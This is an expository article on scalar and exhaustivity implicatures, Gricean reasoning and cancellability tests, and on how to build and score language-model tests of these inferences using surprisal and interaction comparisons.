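# Testing whether language models draw exhaustivity and scalar inferences: cancelable and non-cancelable cases

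## What scalar and exhaustivity inferences are

Scalar implicatures and exhaustivity inferences are conclusions that listeners draw from what a speaker leaves unsaid. If a teacher describes an exam by saying "Some students passed," most listeners will conclude that not all of them did, which is a scalar implicature. If someone asks "What did Mina bring?" and hears "Pizza," they will assume that she brought nothing else, which is an exhaustivity inference. Yet the teacher's sentence would still be true if the whole class had passed, and "Pizza" would still be a true answer if Mina had also brought a salad.

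Linguists call the inference from "some" to "not all" a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" sit on a scale from weaker to stronger. The inference from "pizza" to "only pizza" is an exhaustivity inference, because the listener takes the answer to be complete. Researchers now test whether language models have learned these inferences. Many of the tests rely on the fact that a speaker can often take back such an inference in her next sentence, but cannot take back the literal meaning of her words.

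### Grice's derivation

The standard explanation goes back to lectures that the philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) introduced the noun "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In his opening example, A asks B how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and B answers that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B has not said that the friend is dishonest, but A may well conclude that B thinks he could be.

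Grice assumed that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and he described this cooperation in a set of maxims. The two that matter most here are the first maxim of Quantity, that a speaker should give as much information as the conversation requires, and Quality, that she should say nothing she believes is false or lacks evidence for. When a remark seems to violate the maxims, the listener works out what the speaker must believe if she is still cooperating, and attributes that belief to her.

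*Quantity matters* (Van Tiel 2014) sets out the reasoning for "some" and "all" in five steps, following earlier work by Laurence Horn, Bart Geurts and others. In these steps, φ is what the speaker said, ψ is the stronger thing she could have said, and BEL(ψ) means "the speaker believes ψ".

1. The speaker said φ, "some students passed". Literally this means that at least a couple of students passed, and possibly all.
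2. She could have said ψ, "all students passed". This would have been relevant, and it is more informative, since ψ entails φ and φ does not entail ψ.
3. A cooperative speaker who believed ψ would have said so. So she does not believe it: ¬BEL(ψ).
4. She knows how the exam went, so she has a belief one way or the other: BEL(ψ) ∨ BEL(¬ψ).
5. Therefore she believes that ψ is false: BEL(¬ψ).

The last step is plain logic, but step 4 can easily fail because it is an assumption about how much the speaker knows. If the teacher has marked only half of the exams, her listener can't infer from "some students passed" whether everyone did. The reasoning then stops at step 3, with the ignorance inference that the teacher is in no position to say "all". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she answers, "Some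 athletes smoke." Gina would normally convey that she doesn't know about the rest.

Van Tiel gives several reasons to doubt that "some" literally means "some but not all", a meaning that would make this reasoning unnecessary. If one person says "Sue ate some of the cookies" and another replies "No, she didn't", the reply means that Sue ate none. If "not all" were part of the literal meaning, the reply could also mean that she ate all of them. Similarly, "If she likes coffee, we'll get her a mug" also covers someone who loves coffee, so "like" cannot literally mean "like but not love". Some linguists still place the inference in the grammar or the lexicon, as one reading of an ambiguous sentence, and van Tiel's thesis is largely an argument against them.

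Step 2 faces a more awkward objection. Many relevant statements are stronger than "some athletes smoke", such as "several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke". The same five steps would lead a listener to conclude that the speaker believes those are false too, but nobody draws that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unsolved problem for the theory. The derivation works only once something else has determined which alternatives count. For words like "some", the usual answer is a lexical scale, a set of words that differ in informativeness and are lexicalised to the same degree, such as "some" and "all", "or" and "and", "like" and "love", or "warm" and "hot". This excludes "13% of all", which is a phrase made up for the occasion, but it is less clear why it should exclude "several".

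### Exhaustivity and the question under discussion

Exhaustivity inferences follow from the same five steps. Let φ be "Mina brought pizza" and ψ be "Mina brought pizza and salad". The speaker said φ when she could have said ψ, and she presumably saw what Mina brought, so she believes ψ is false. Since she believes Mina brought pizza, she must believe Mina didn't bring salad. The listener can repeat this reasoning for drinks, cake and anything else Mina might have brought.

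Scalar and exhaustivity inferences differ in where their alternatives come from. "Salad" is not a stronger word than "pizza" on any scale, and the two compete here only because someone asked what Mina brought. Ad hoc scales, which are pairs of words that compete only in the right setting, fall between these two cases. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures using corpora*, illustrates them with "write" and "send". "I wrote the email" suggests "I haven't sent it" when the listener cares about sending, but most of the time it does not.

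The question under discussion is the question that the people in a conversation have accepted and are trying to answer. Its possible answers are the alternatives from which the next speaker chooses. Often nobody has asked it aloud, and listeners infer it from the context and from which word the speaker stresses. The definition comes from Roberts (2012), *Information structure in discourse*, which circulated as a working paper from 1996. Roberts models a discourse as a game in which questions set goals and assertions help meet them. On this view, Quantity favours a complete answer over a partial one, so a listener who hears only "pizza" can reasonably treat the list as complete.

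The inference can disappear when the question changes. If the host asks whether anyone has brought something hot, "Mina brought pizza" fully answers the question, and the listener has no reason to conclude anything about salad. Scalar inferences also depend on the question. "Some students passed" suggests "not all" much more strongly in reply to "Did all the students pass?" than in reply to "Did any students pass?" *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) uses this effect, placing the same sentence with "some" after different questions so that people would interpret it differently.

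### Entailment, implicature, presupposition

A single sentence can carry several kinds of inference, and a test has to distinguish them. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with "Jo ate some of the cake".

| Inference from "Jo ate some of the cake" | Kind | Can the speaker go on to deny it? | Does it survive in "Did Jo eat some of the cake?" |
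|---|---|---|---|
| Jo ate at least a little cake | Entailment | No | No |
| Jo did not eat all of it | Scalar implicature | Yes | No |
| There was a cake | Presupposition | No | Yes |

An entailment follows from a sentence's literal meaning, so the sentence cannot be true if the entailment is false. A presupposition is something the speaker takes for granted, and it usually remains when she negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "Jo's cat yawned", "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" all presuppose that Jo has a cat. The "No" in the table's last row applies to plain statements. When a speaker negates the sentence, she can sometimes deny the presupposition too, as in "Harry doesn't know he got promoted, because he didn't; it was just a rumour."

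The third column describes cancellation. "Some students passed; in fact, all did" is consistent, because the second half removes the "not all" inference and the first half remains true. "Some students passed; in fact, none did" is a contradiction, because the second half denies what the first half literally means. "Only some students passed; in fact, all did" is also a contradiction, because "only" makes "not all" part of the sentence's meaning rather than something the speaker merely suggests. "Some but not all students passed" blocks cancellation in the same way, and so does "only" in the other example, "Mina brought only pizza; in fact, she brought salad too."

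Grice distinguished two ways of cancelling an implicature. The speaker can cancel it explicitly by adding a clause like "in fact, all did", or the same words can occur in a context where the inference never arises, as with the host who wanted something hot. Grice thought that an implicature of the "some" kind must be cancellable, though linguists have since disputed how much passing or failing this test proves.

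### Scalar diversity

Scalar diversity is the finding that some pairs of words trigger scalar implicatures far more often than others, even though the reasoning from the weaker to the stronger word is the same each time. For example, people very often infer "not all" from "some", but they infer "not hot" from "warm" much less often.

Van Tiel measured this with 43 scales and 25 participants recruited online. In each trial a character made a short statement, such as "She is intelligent", and participants said whether they would conclude that, according to the speaker, the woman was not brilliant. The share of "yes" answers ran from 4% for seven pairs of adjectives to 100% for "cheap" and "free" and for "sometimes" and "always". Asking people directly about an inference produces higher rates than asking whether a sentence fits the facts, so the order of the scales is more informative than any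 single percentage. The variation between scales is not in doubt. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) combines rates for 148 scales from four datasets that all used this yes-or-no method.

Even for "some", the strength of the "not all" inference varies between sentences. Degen took 1,363 uses of the word from recorded telephone conversations and showed participants each one alongside a copy in which "some" had become "some, but not all". Participants rated how similar the two were on a scale from 1 to 7, and a high rating meant that the speaker had conveyed "not all" anyway. "I sold some of them" scored 6.8, while "That would take some planning" scored 1.4. Only 44.7% of all ratings lay above the midpoint, although textbooks treat the inference as the default. Degen argued that the spread did not arise simply because participants felt obliged to use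 the whole scale, since random use would have pushed the average for each sentence towards the middle, and many sentences came out clearly high or clearly low.

For adjectives, Aparicio and Ronai (2025), in *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales*, also found that inference rates differ within a single scale as well as between scales. This variation makes "some" and "all" a risky basis for general claims, yet earlier work on language models often tested only that pair, as *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) observes. A model that handles the pair well may have learned much about "some" but little about the kind of reasoning Grice described. Models should also be judged against human rates, so if people seldom infer "not hot" from "warm", a model that always does so does not understand the word better than they do.

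### Language models

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict each token from those before it, which produces a base model. They can then train it further, typically on examples of requests with good replies and on judgements of which replies are better, to produce an instruction-tuned model that follows instructions and answers questions. A researcher can give a base model the text "Some students passed. In fact," and compare the probabilities of "all" and "none" as the next word. She can do the same with an instruction-tuned model if its developer makes the probabilities available, and she can also ask it directly whether it would conclude that not all of the students passed.

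## What a cancellation test can and cannot show

A cancellation test is a short argument about what a sentence entails. Applied to "some" and "not all", it goes like this.

1. A speaker who asserts a sentence and then denies one of its entailments contradicts herself.
2. A speaker who says "Some students passed; in fact, all did" does not contradict herself.
3. So "Some students passed" does not entail that not all of them passed.

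The argument is valid, and line 1 only states what an entailment is. Whether the argument is sound depends on line 2, which requires someone to judge whether the sentence is consistent.

An inference isn't necessarily part of the literal meaning just because a speaker cannot withdraw it. "Jo's cat yawned; in fact, Jo has no cat" sounds as bad as most contradictions, but the speaker is denying a presupposition. Some implicatures are also hard to withdraw, and these cause most of the difficulty in interpreting the test.

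The reverse argument can at most show that an inference is not a conversational implicature. It cannot show whether the inference is an entailment or a presupposition. If Grice was right that all conversational implicatures are cancelable, then an inference that no speaker can ever withdraw is not a conversational implicature. Blome-Tillmann (2008), in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*, notes that philosophers have traditionally treated the cancellability test as the most reliable way to tell implicatures from entailments and presuppositions, and have relied on it in fields as different as ethics and the philosophy of mind.

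### Cancelling by denial and by context

Grice thought that speakers can always cancel an implicature because a listener derives it by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, and a speaker is free to opt out. She can say that she is opting out, or the setting can make it clear. His later formulation makes both kinds of cancellation easier to check. An implicature that p is explicitly cancelable if the speaker can acceptably add "but not p" or "I do not mean to imply that p", and contextually cancelable if there are situations in which saying the same words would not implicate p.

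"Contextual cancellation" is an odd name, because no inference arises that anyone could cancel. Lauer's *Mandatory implicatures in Gricean pragmatics* therefore distinguishes two properties. An inference is optional if a sincere speaker can sometimes use the words without it arising, and cancelable if she can call it off in a context where it would otherwise arise. The "not all" inference is both. It largely disappears when "Some students passed" answers "Did any students pass?", even though the speaker has withdrawn nothing.

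Context also affects whether an explicit denial sounds right. In *Approaches to scalar inferences*, Van Tiel gives two exchanges. In the first, B explains that people with at least two children get a state benefit, and A answers, "I have two children. In fact, I have four." This sounds fine because two children are enough to qualify, so A had a good reason to mention two. In the second, B has asked how many children A has, and the same answer sounds wrong because A had no reason to stop at two when B wanted the number.

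A does not contradict herself in either exchange. If "I have two children" and "I have four" could not both be true, that would also hold in the conversation about benefits. This gives three kinds of withdrawal, ranked from worst to best.

| Step | Example | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | "It is likely to rain; in fact, it is impossible." | The two halves cannot both be true |
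| Infelicitous withdrawal | "How many children do you have?" "I have two children. In fact, I have four." | Both halves can be true, but the speaker had no good reason to say "two" |
| Acceptable withdrawal | "Parents of at least two children get a benefit." "I have two children. In fact, I have four." | Nothing |

We can tell a contradiction from an infelicitous withdrawal by putting the same words in a different context, because a better context can repair the withdrawal but not the contradiction. The main defence of Grice's principle against its best-known counterexample relies on the same idea.

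### Sarcasm on a train

The philosopher Matthew Weiner argued in 2006 that speakers cannot explicitly cancel some implicatures. In his example, Alice is sprawled across two seats of a crowded train, and Sarah, who is standing, says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room, meaning that Alice should move over. Sarah then claims to be merely curious and denies that Alice ought to move. Her words look like a cancellation, but she is still telling Alice to move, only more rudely. Adding "I mean it" wouldn't help, because Alice would hear that as sarcasm too.

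Blome-Tillmann accepts that this refutes Grice's principle as stated, and responds with a case set on a spaceship. Sarah is testing a beam that should pin Alice to the seats she is lying across. She asks over the intercom whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room. Alice is baffled and points out that nobody else wants to sit down. Sarah apologises, says she didn't mean to imply that Alice should move, and explains the experiment. The same question carries the same implicature, and Sarah withdraws it without difficulty. Blome-Tillmann concludes that Grice needed a weaker principle: for any conversational implicature, there is some context, perhaps different from the speaker's, in which the words carry the implicature and the speaker can explicitly cancel it.

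*Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* gives another reply, that Weiner has shown only that a speaker can't cancel an implicature she does not intend to cancel. In the train example, Sarah wants Alice to move, so it is no surprise that she doesn't take the suggestion back. This seems right about the example, but it makes cancellation depend on what the speaker privately intends, which is awkward for anyone who can see only the sentences.

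The weakened principle is probably true, but testing it gives stronger evidence that an inference is cancelable than that it is not. A single context in which the withdrawal works shows that the inference is cancelable, but a withdrawal that fails in twenty contexts might still work in another. An experimenter who finds that people reject a withdrawal in every item has shown that the inference is hard to withdraw in those items, and needs some other argument to conclude that it is non-cancelable.

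In Weiner's case, Sarah's addition sounds fine but cancels nothing. Åkerman (2014), in *Infelicitous Cancellation*, describes the opposite failure, in which a cancellation succeeds but the result sounds absurd. Someone asks whether you like your new job and you say "Yes and no", which conveys that you like it in some respects and not in others. If you then say that you don't mean to imply *that*, you have withdrawn the implicature, and what remains is a plain contradiction. Åkerman concludes that checking whether the result sounds felicitous is not, in general, a reliable way to find out whether a cancellation has worked.

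The danger is smaller for scalar items than this may suggest, since "Some students passed" makes sense without its implicature. But an item writer can still run into it. Åkerman mentions a speaker who says that some Dutch men are above the average height for Dutch men, and then that in fact all of them are. This follows the usual template for cancelling "not all", but it fails because the members of a group can't all be above the group's average.

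### Implicatures that seem obligatory

A more serious challenge concerns the "not all" inference itself. Magri (2009), in *A Theory of Individual-Level Predicates Based on Blind Mandatory Implicatures*, uses a scalar implicature to explain why "John is sometimes tall" sounds odd. The sentence triggers the inference that John is not always tall, which clashes with the common knowledge that people don't become tall and stop being tall from day to day.

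Kandala (2025), in *Conjoined Predication and Scalar Implicature*, applies the same reasoning to "Some Italians come from a warm country". The sentence triggers the inference "not all Italians come from a warm country". But Italians all come from the same country, so if some come from a warm one, all do. For this inference to explain why the sentence sounds odd, listeners must draw it before they consult what they know about Italy, and must keep it even though it is obviously false. Magri calls such implicatures mandatory and blind.

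Magri took this as evidence against Grice. In a passage that Lauer quotes, Magri describes Gricean inferences as "optional, cancellable, and suspendable". If "not all" were such an inference, a listener who knows where Italians come from should drop it, and the sentence would be dull but acceptable.

Van Tiel answers with a fully Gricean explanation, using the sentence "Some triangles have three sides". A listener tries to work out why the speaker said what she did. The parent who said "two children" had a good reason when the subject was benefits. Nobody has a good reason to say "some triangles" when "all triangles" is true and "triangles" is shorter still. The listener can only conclude that the speaker believes, unreasonably, that some triangles have a different number of sides. On this view, common knowledge doesn't remove the inference because the inference is about what the speaker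 believes, and people can believe things that conflict with common knowledge.

Lauer argues that Gricean inferences are not always optional. Suppose two people in San Francisco are planning a dinner party and one asks whether John is in town. "No, he is in Europe" does not suggest that the speaker is unsure where in Europe he is, because his exact location doesn't matter. "No, he is in Paris or in London" does suggest that she doesn't know which, or has some reason for not saying, even though it matters just as little. According to Lauer, this is because "Paris or London" is longer and less informative than "Paris" or "London" alone, and contains both shorter answers. Speakers prefer brevity in every conversation, other things being equal, so a listener who hears the longer form must always suppose that the speaker had a reason for using it. On this account, the implicature is mandatory even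 though the listener derives it by Gricean reasoning.

This is a good argument about "or", but it doesn't apply directly to "some". Lauer himself thinks that implicatures based on Quantity alone, including "not all", are never mandatory, because Quantity requires only relevant information. Extending the argument to the triangle sentence also requires van Tiel's observation that a shorter and better sentence was available.

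Magri's theory has trouble explaining why "Some Italians come from a warm country and are blond" is odd, because the implicature, that not all Italians come from a warm country and are blond, is true and contradicts nothing. Kandala reports that Magri acknowledged this puzzle in 2016 but left it unsolved. Kandala proposes that listeners take the two predicates together and reach a contradiction with common knowledge indirectly. The oddness also goes away if the speaker first says that Italians come from a warm country and then adds that some of them come from a warm country and are blond. According to Magri, the first sentence settles whether Italians come from a warm country, so the alternative that caused the oddness is no longer relevant. Even an obligatory implicature therefore depends on what was said earlier in the conversation.

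Both sides assume that people who find such sentences wrong have derived "not all". Kissine and De Brabanter (2023), in *Pragmatic responses to under-informative some-statements are not scalar implicatures*, tested this in three experiments. Participants judged whether a sentence with "some" fitted a picture, then chose which of two paraphrases matched the sentence. People who rejected "some" for a picture in which "all" was true had done so without explicitly entertaining "some but not all". They may simply have noticed that nobody would describe the picture that way.

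The same article collects rates from earlier work on sentences of this kind. Participants judged under-informative sentences false in about 30 to 40% of responses when asked about falsity, and infelicitous in 80 to 98% when asked about infelicity. The numbers come from different studies, so the comparison is not controlled, but the gap is large. Most people seem to accept that a sentence with "some" is true when "all" is true, but still find it infelicitous. A researcher who asks only one of the two questions can easily mistake this middle step of the scale for one of its ends.

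### A silent "only"

Line 3 of the argument also needs an amendment. Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector defend a grammatical theory of scalar inferences, in which a sentence can contain an unpronounced operator that means roughly "only". With the operator, "It is likely to rain" amounts to "It is only likely to rain", which entails that rain is not certain. Without the operator, the sentence does not entail this.

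On this theory "Some students passed" is ambiguous, and a speaker who continues "in fact, all did" shows that she meant the sentence without the operator. Van Tiel compares this with an ordinary ambiguity. "Every student speaks two languages" might mean that there are two particular languages that all of them speak, and a speaker can rule this out by continuing, "But they do not all speak the same two languages." She removes an inference without contradicting herself, yet nobody would call that inference an implicature. So the cancellation test shows that "Some students passed" has at least one reading that does not entail "not all", though it may well have another that does.

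Proponents of the theory disagree about when the operator appears. Magri holds that it is always present but has no effect when the stronger alternative is irrelevant. Others attach it only where it makes the whole sentence stronger. Van Tiel, who favours Grice, objects that cancelability follows from Grice's theory, whereas rival theories have to stipulate it. He concedes that this objection has limited force, partly because of counterexamples like Weiner's and partly because readings of ambiguous sentences can be cancelled too.

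The evidence that does bear on the choice between Grice's theory and the grammatical theory comes from sentences in which "some" or "or" is embedded under another expression. In an experiment by Bart Geurts and Nausicaa Pouscoulous that van Tiel describes, over 90% of participants agreed that "Fred heard some of the Verdi operas" implies that he did not hear them all, but only 27% agreed that "All students heard some of the Verdi operas" implies that none of the students heard them all. The low figure counts against Chierchia and his colleagues, who expect the second kind of inference to be freely available. On the other hand, "Everyone is allowed to eat pizza or pasta" implies that each person may choose, and this inference is easier to derive in the grammatical theory than in Grice's.

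A cancellation test cannot decide between the two theories, whether the subject is a person or a language model. Both theories allow "Some students passed; in fact, all did". Both also rule out "Only some students passed; in fact, all did", because the explicit "only" is part of every reading.

### Clefts

A cleft singles out one part of a statement by splitting the statement into two clauses, so that "Mary called" becomes "It was Mary who called". This sentence entails that Mary called and presupposes that somebody called. Listeners usually also conclude that nobody else called, but it is much less clear what kind of inference this is.

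A speaker can follow "Mary called" with "In fact, John called too," but adding this to "Only Mary called" produces a contradiction. After the cleft "It was Mary who called," it sounds wrong, but it is hard to tell whether the two sentences are incompatible or the speaker just began in a misleading way. A single cancellation test therefore leaves the cleft somewhere between the lower two steps of the scale.

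Clefts and "only" behave differently under negation. "It is not true that only Mary called" can be true when Mary and John both called, but "It wasn't Mary who called" cannot, because it means that Mary didn't call. If the cleft simply asserted that only Mary called, its negation would be true when both of them called. So a cleft does not assert exhaustivity the way "only" does, however badly people react when a speaker tries to withdraw the inference.

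The remaining possibilities are a presupposition and an implicature that resists cancellation, and there are arguments for each. Amiraz shows in *Not all scalar inferences are alike* how a construction can prevent context from cancelling an inference. A teacher has given her class the wrong exam, a much harder one, and expected everybody to fail, but everybody passed. She can tell them, "I was surprised that you didn't all fail!" She cannot say, "I was surprised that not all of you failed!", because that implies that some of them did. The two sentences use nearly the same words and express the same proposition.

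Amiraz proposes that "not all of you failed" works like a negated cleft such as "It's not every student who failed". Both presuppose a question, here "How many of you failed?", and accepting the question means accepting that one of its positive answers is true. Facts that everyone in the room knows can stop an implicature from arising, but they cannot stop a presupposition, so the sentence clashes with those facts. "The cookies did not all burn" and "Not all of the cookies burned" both suggest that some burned, and they behave differently only inside a larger sentence. An experimenter who tested only the simple versions would conclude that the two constructions are alike.

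This accounts for the inference that somebody called, but not by itself for the inference that nobody else did. Lauer's reasoning suggests that the second inference could be pragmatic. A cleft is longer than the plain sentence, so a listener will look for the speaker's reason for using it, and one obvious reason is that she is giving the complete answer. Grice's account allows for this, because he expected different ways of saying the same thing to normally convey the same implicature, except where the implicature arises from the manner of expression. If clefts work this way, the exhaustivity inference should weaken when the context supplies a different reason for the longer form. It should weaken less if it is a presupposition. Researchers therefore need to vary the conversation around a cleft, and to ask separately whether the continuation is contradictory and whether it is odd.

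### Three cases for a model test

A researcher learns very little from giving a language model only "Some students passed; in fact, all did," whatever the result. She needs at least three items.

| Item | Purpose | What a competent speaker should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Some students passed; in fact, none did." | Contradiction baseline | Reject |
| "Some students passed; in fact, all did." | Cancelable case | Accept |
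| "Only some students passed; in fact, all did." | Non-cancelable case | Reject |

A model that accepts all three may have learned that people say "in fact" before something surprising, without learning anything about "some", while one that rejects all three may penalise any speaker who seems to change her mind. Both fail, but each would look competent on a test containing only the items it gets right. The baseline measures how strongly the model responds to a real contradiction, so the researcher can see whether its response to a cancelable case is nearly as strong. The item with "only" has the same ending as the cancelable case, so a general preference for the words "all did" can't explain a difference between them.

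This set does not catch a model that reads "some" only literally, as "some and possibly all". Such a model would answer every item correctly. It would accept "in fact, all did" because it had never concluded "not all", so the speaker would have nothing to withdraw. To rule this out, the researcher needs separate evidence that the model draws the inference, and the middle step of the scale can supply some. A reader who draws implicatures should find "I have two children. In fact, I have four" worse after "How many children do you have?" than after the remark about benefits. A strictly literal reader should find it equally consistent in both places.

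## How a test item is built and scored

The three sentences about the exam show which continuations a competent speaker accepts, but a base model only assigns probabilities to tokens. The researcher therefore has to write items in which a difference in probability would be evidence about cancelability, and then decide which difference to compute.

### The parts of an item

Exhaustivity inferences make a good worked example because their alternatives come from the conversation, so the researcher has to write them into the dialogue. Shin and Trott (2024) wrote 48 such items in Korean for *Do language models capture implied discourse meanings?*, and the item below adapts their template.

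| Part | Text | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Guests at the party could bring pizza, salad or both. Ana helped Mina carry her food in. Leo arrived late. | Makes salad an alternative to pizza, and gives Ana knowledge that Leo lacks |
| Question | Leo asks what Mina brought. | Calls for a complete list |
| Answer | "She brought pizza." *or* "She brought only pizza." | The plain answer leaves the inference cancelable, and "only" does not |
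| Continuation | "She also brought salad." *or* "She didn't bring salad." | Withdraws the inference or keeps it |

The context has to make clear that Ana knows the facts, because the inference depends on her knowing them. For a similar purpose, Shin and Trott gave their human participants a longer story in which the woman who asks what a runner won has skipped the race and the woman who answers took part.

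Two answers and two continuations make four versions of the item. The Korean items did not need "only" in the answer, because Korean has two object markers that differ in whether the speaker can withdraw the inference. English has no such pair, so this item uses "only" to make the inference one the speaker cannot withdraw. Shin and Trott used "only" in a third kind of continuation, as a baseline. In it, the speaker says that the runner received a medal and then contradicts this by saying that she received only a trophy.

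### From tokens to a score

The researcher gives the model the context, question and answer, and reads off the probability of each token in the continuation. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole continuation. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(c | u) = Σₜ log p(cₜ | u, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

Here u is everything up to and including the answer, c is the continuation, and cₜ is its t-th token. The sum covers only the tokens of the continuation. Dividing it by the number of those tokens gives the average log probability per token, and reversing the sign gives the average surprisal per token, which Shin and Trott used. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

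The choice between the total and the average can reverse a result. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Continuation | Surprisal of each token in bits | Total | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| She also brought salad. | She 1, also 3, brought 1, salad 2, full stop 1 | 8 | 1.6 |
| She didn't bring salad. | She 1, didn 4, 't 0, bring 1, salad 2, full stop 1 | 9 | 1.5 |

"She also brought salad" is more expected than "She didn't bring salad" when scored by total surprisal, but less expected when scored by average surprisal per token. Many models split "didn't" into two tokens, and the second is almost certain once the first has appeared, so it adds almost nothing to the total but lowers the average.

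### Why one comparison is not enough

A model may give "She didn't bring salad" a higher probability than "She also brought salad" after the plain answer without having drawn the exhaustivity inference. The two continuations differ in length and wording, and one may describe a more common situation.

Word frequency has a large effect on the probability a language model gives a sentence. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested this with BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains an error. It rebuilt all 67 types of pair with common, rare and very rare words, using 67,000 pairs at each level. From the most common words to the rarest, the log probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell by 2.58 on average. But the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence was more probable fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points across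 seven base models. Rare words lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair by about the same amount, so comparing the two removed most of the effect.

This supports using carefully matched pairs, but the losses were largest where the contrast depended on knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive. Knowing that "hot" is stronger than "warm" is the same kind of knowledge, so a scalar test with rare words may show larger losses than White and Arase's averages suggest.

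World knowledge can outweigh grammaticality in the probability a model gives a sentence. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A model could reasonably give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability, because people write about men far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. The older model GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because texts usually mention only one moon.

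The direct measure in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". It counts the model as drawing the implicature if the negated sentence is more probable. But the negated sentence has an extra word, and people may well follow "good" with "excellent" to strengthen their praise. A model could therefore fail the comparison for reasons unrelated to implicature, and a baseline is needed to detect this.

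### The difference between two differences

The remedy is to compare the same two continuations after two different answers. Let S(c | a) be the surprisal of continuation c after answer a. W is the continuation that withdraws the inference, "She also brought salad", and K is the one that keeps it, "She didn't bring salad". The quantity of interest is then

interaction = [S(W | only) − S(K | only)] − [S(W | plain) − S(K | plain)]

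Each bracket measures how much more surprising it is to withdraw the inference than to keep it. The interaction measures how much "only" increases that gap. Here are invented surprisals, in bits per token, for a model that tracks cancelability.

| Continuation | After "She brought pizza." | After "She brought only pizza." |
|---|---|---|
| She also brought salad. | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| She didn't bring salad. | 2.3 | 2.2 |
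| Difference | −0.3 | 1.9 |

The interaction is 1.9 − (−0.3) = 2.2 bits. Another model might give a low probability to "She also brought salad" wherever it occurs, perhaps because its training text contained few sentences of that form. These numbers are also invented.

| Continuation | After "She brought pizza." | After "She brought only pizza." |
|---|---|---|
| She also brought salad. | 3.9 | 4.1 |
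| She didn't bring salad. | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The interaction is zero. After "only", the withdrawal has a surprisal of 4.1 bits in both models, much higher than that of the alternative. A researcher who tested only the answer with "only" would conclude that both models interpret the word correctly. One who tested only the plain answer might conclude that the second model has a strong exhaustivity inference, when it actually assigns the withdrawal a low probability after either answer.

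A little algebra shows what the subtraction removes. Suppose the surprisal of a continuation is the sum of a cost α that belongs to the sentence itself (its length, its words, how plausible it is), a cost β that the answer adds to anything that follows it, and a penalty γ for contradicting the answer. Only "She also brought salad" after "only" incurs γ. Then

S(W | only) − S(K | only) = α(W) − α(K) + γ

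S(W | plain) − S(K | plain) = α(W) − α(K)

and the interaction is γ. Neither α nor β survives.

This assumes that the effects on surprisal add up, but there is reason to doubt this. "She brought only pizza. She didn't bring salad" is redundant, since the first sentence entails the second. If speakers followed Grice's maxims closely, they would rarely say this, and K would become more surprising after "only". In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a formula that uses model probabilities to detect entailment, assuming that speakers avoid redundancy. With models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, the formula worked on the general-purpose entailment datasets only with its sign reversed, because entailed continuations tended to be *more* probable.

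People repeat themselves. In samples of books, news, reviews and other web text, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them, far more than their model of a non-redundant speaker allows. About 44% of these were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer, for example, complains of finding a lemon in a beer, then adds that it was a lemon, not an orange.

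The redundancy matters because a drop in the surprisal of K produces a positive interaction even if γ is zero. If "only" lowered K from 2.3 to 1.3 bits and left W unchanged, the interaction would be 1.0, which would wrongly suggest that the contradiction had affected the model. The researcher should therefore report all four averages and check that W is more surprising after "only", as in the first invented model, where it rises from 2.0 to 4.1 bits.

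With many items, a regression can estimate the interaction. Shin and Trott predicted surprisal from the marker, the continuation and the product of the two, with a separate baseline for each item. The coefficient on the product is the estimate. Of their six models, only GPT-3 showed an interaction for the marker whose inference speakers cannot withdraw.

As with the exam sentences, a strictly literal reader would also produce a positive interaction. To detect such a reader, the researcher can do the same calculation but vary the question instead of the answer, comparing "What did Mina bring?" with "Did anyone bring something hot?" A model that draws the inference should be more surprised by the withdrawal, relative to K, after the first question than after the second. The control is less clean here, because "She didn't bring salad" is an odd thing to say when nobody has asked about salad.

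### What string probabilities can reveal

Hu and colleagues provide a theory of why such comparisons work at all. They treat a sentence as the product of a message that somebody wanted to express and a process that expresses it with or without a grammatical error. The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

where m is a message, and g is 1 if the speaker expresses it grammatically and 0 if not. Errors are rare, so for a grammatical sentence the formula reduces to approximately log P(s) ≈ log P(m). A sentence with one error has roughly the probability of the message the speaker was probably aiming for, lowered because errors are rare. Two sentences with the same message and different grammar therefore differ in probability because of the grammar, and two sentences with different messages can differ for any reason.

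Three predictions of this account were tested on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3. One prediction was that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, since the sentences share a message. They did, and the correlation generally weakened as the two sentences grew further apart in meaning. Another was that differences in log probability would match differences in how acceptable people find the two sentences. This held in both languages, but the expected weakening for pairs further apart in meaning appeared only in English.

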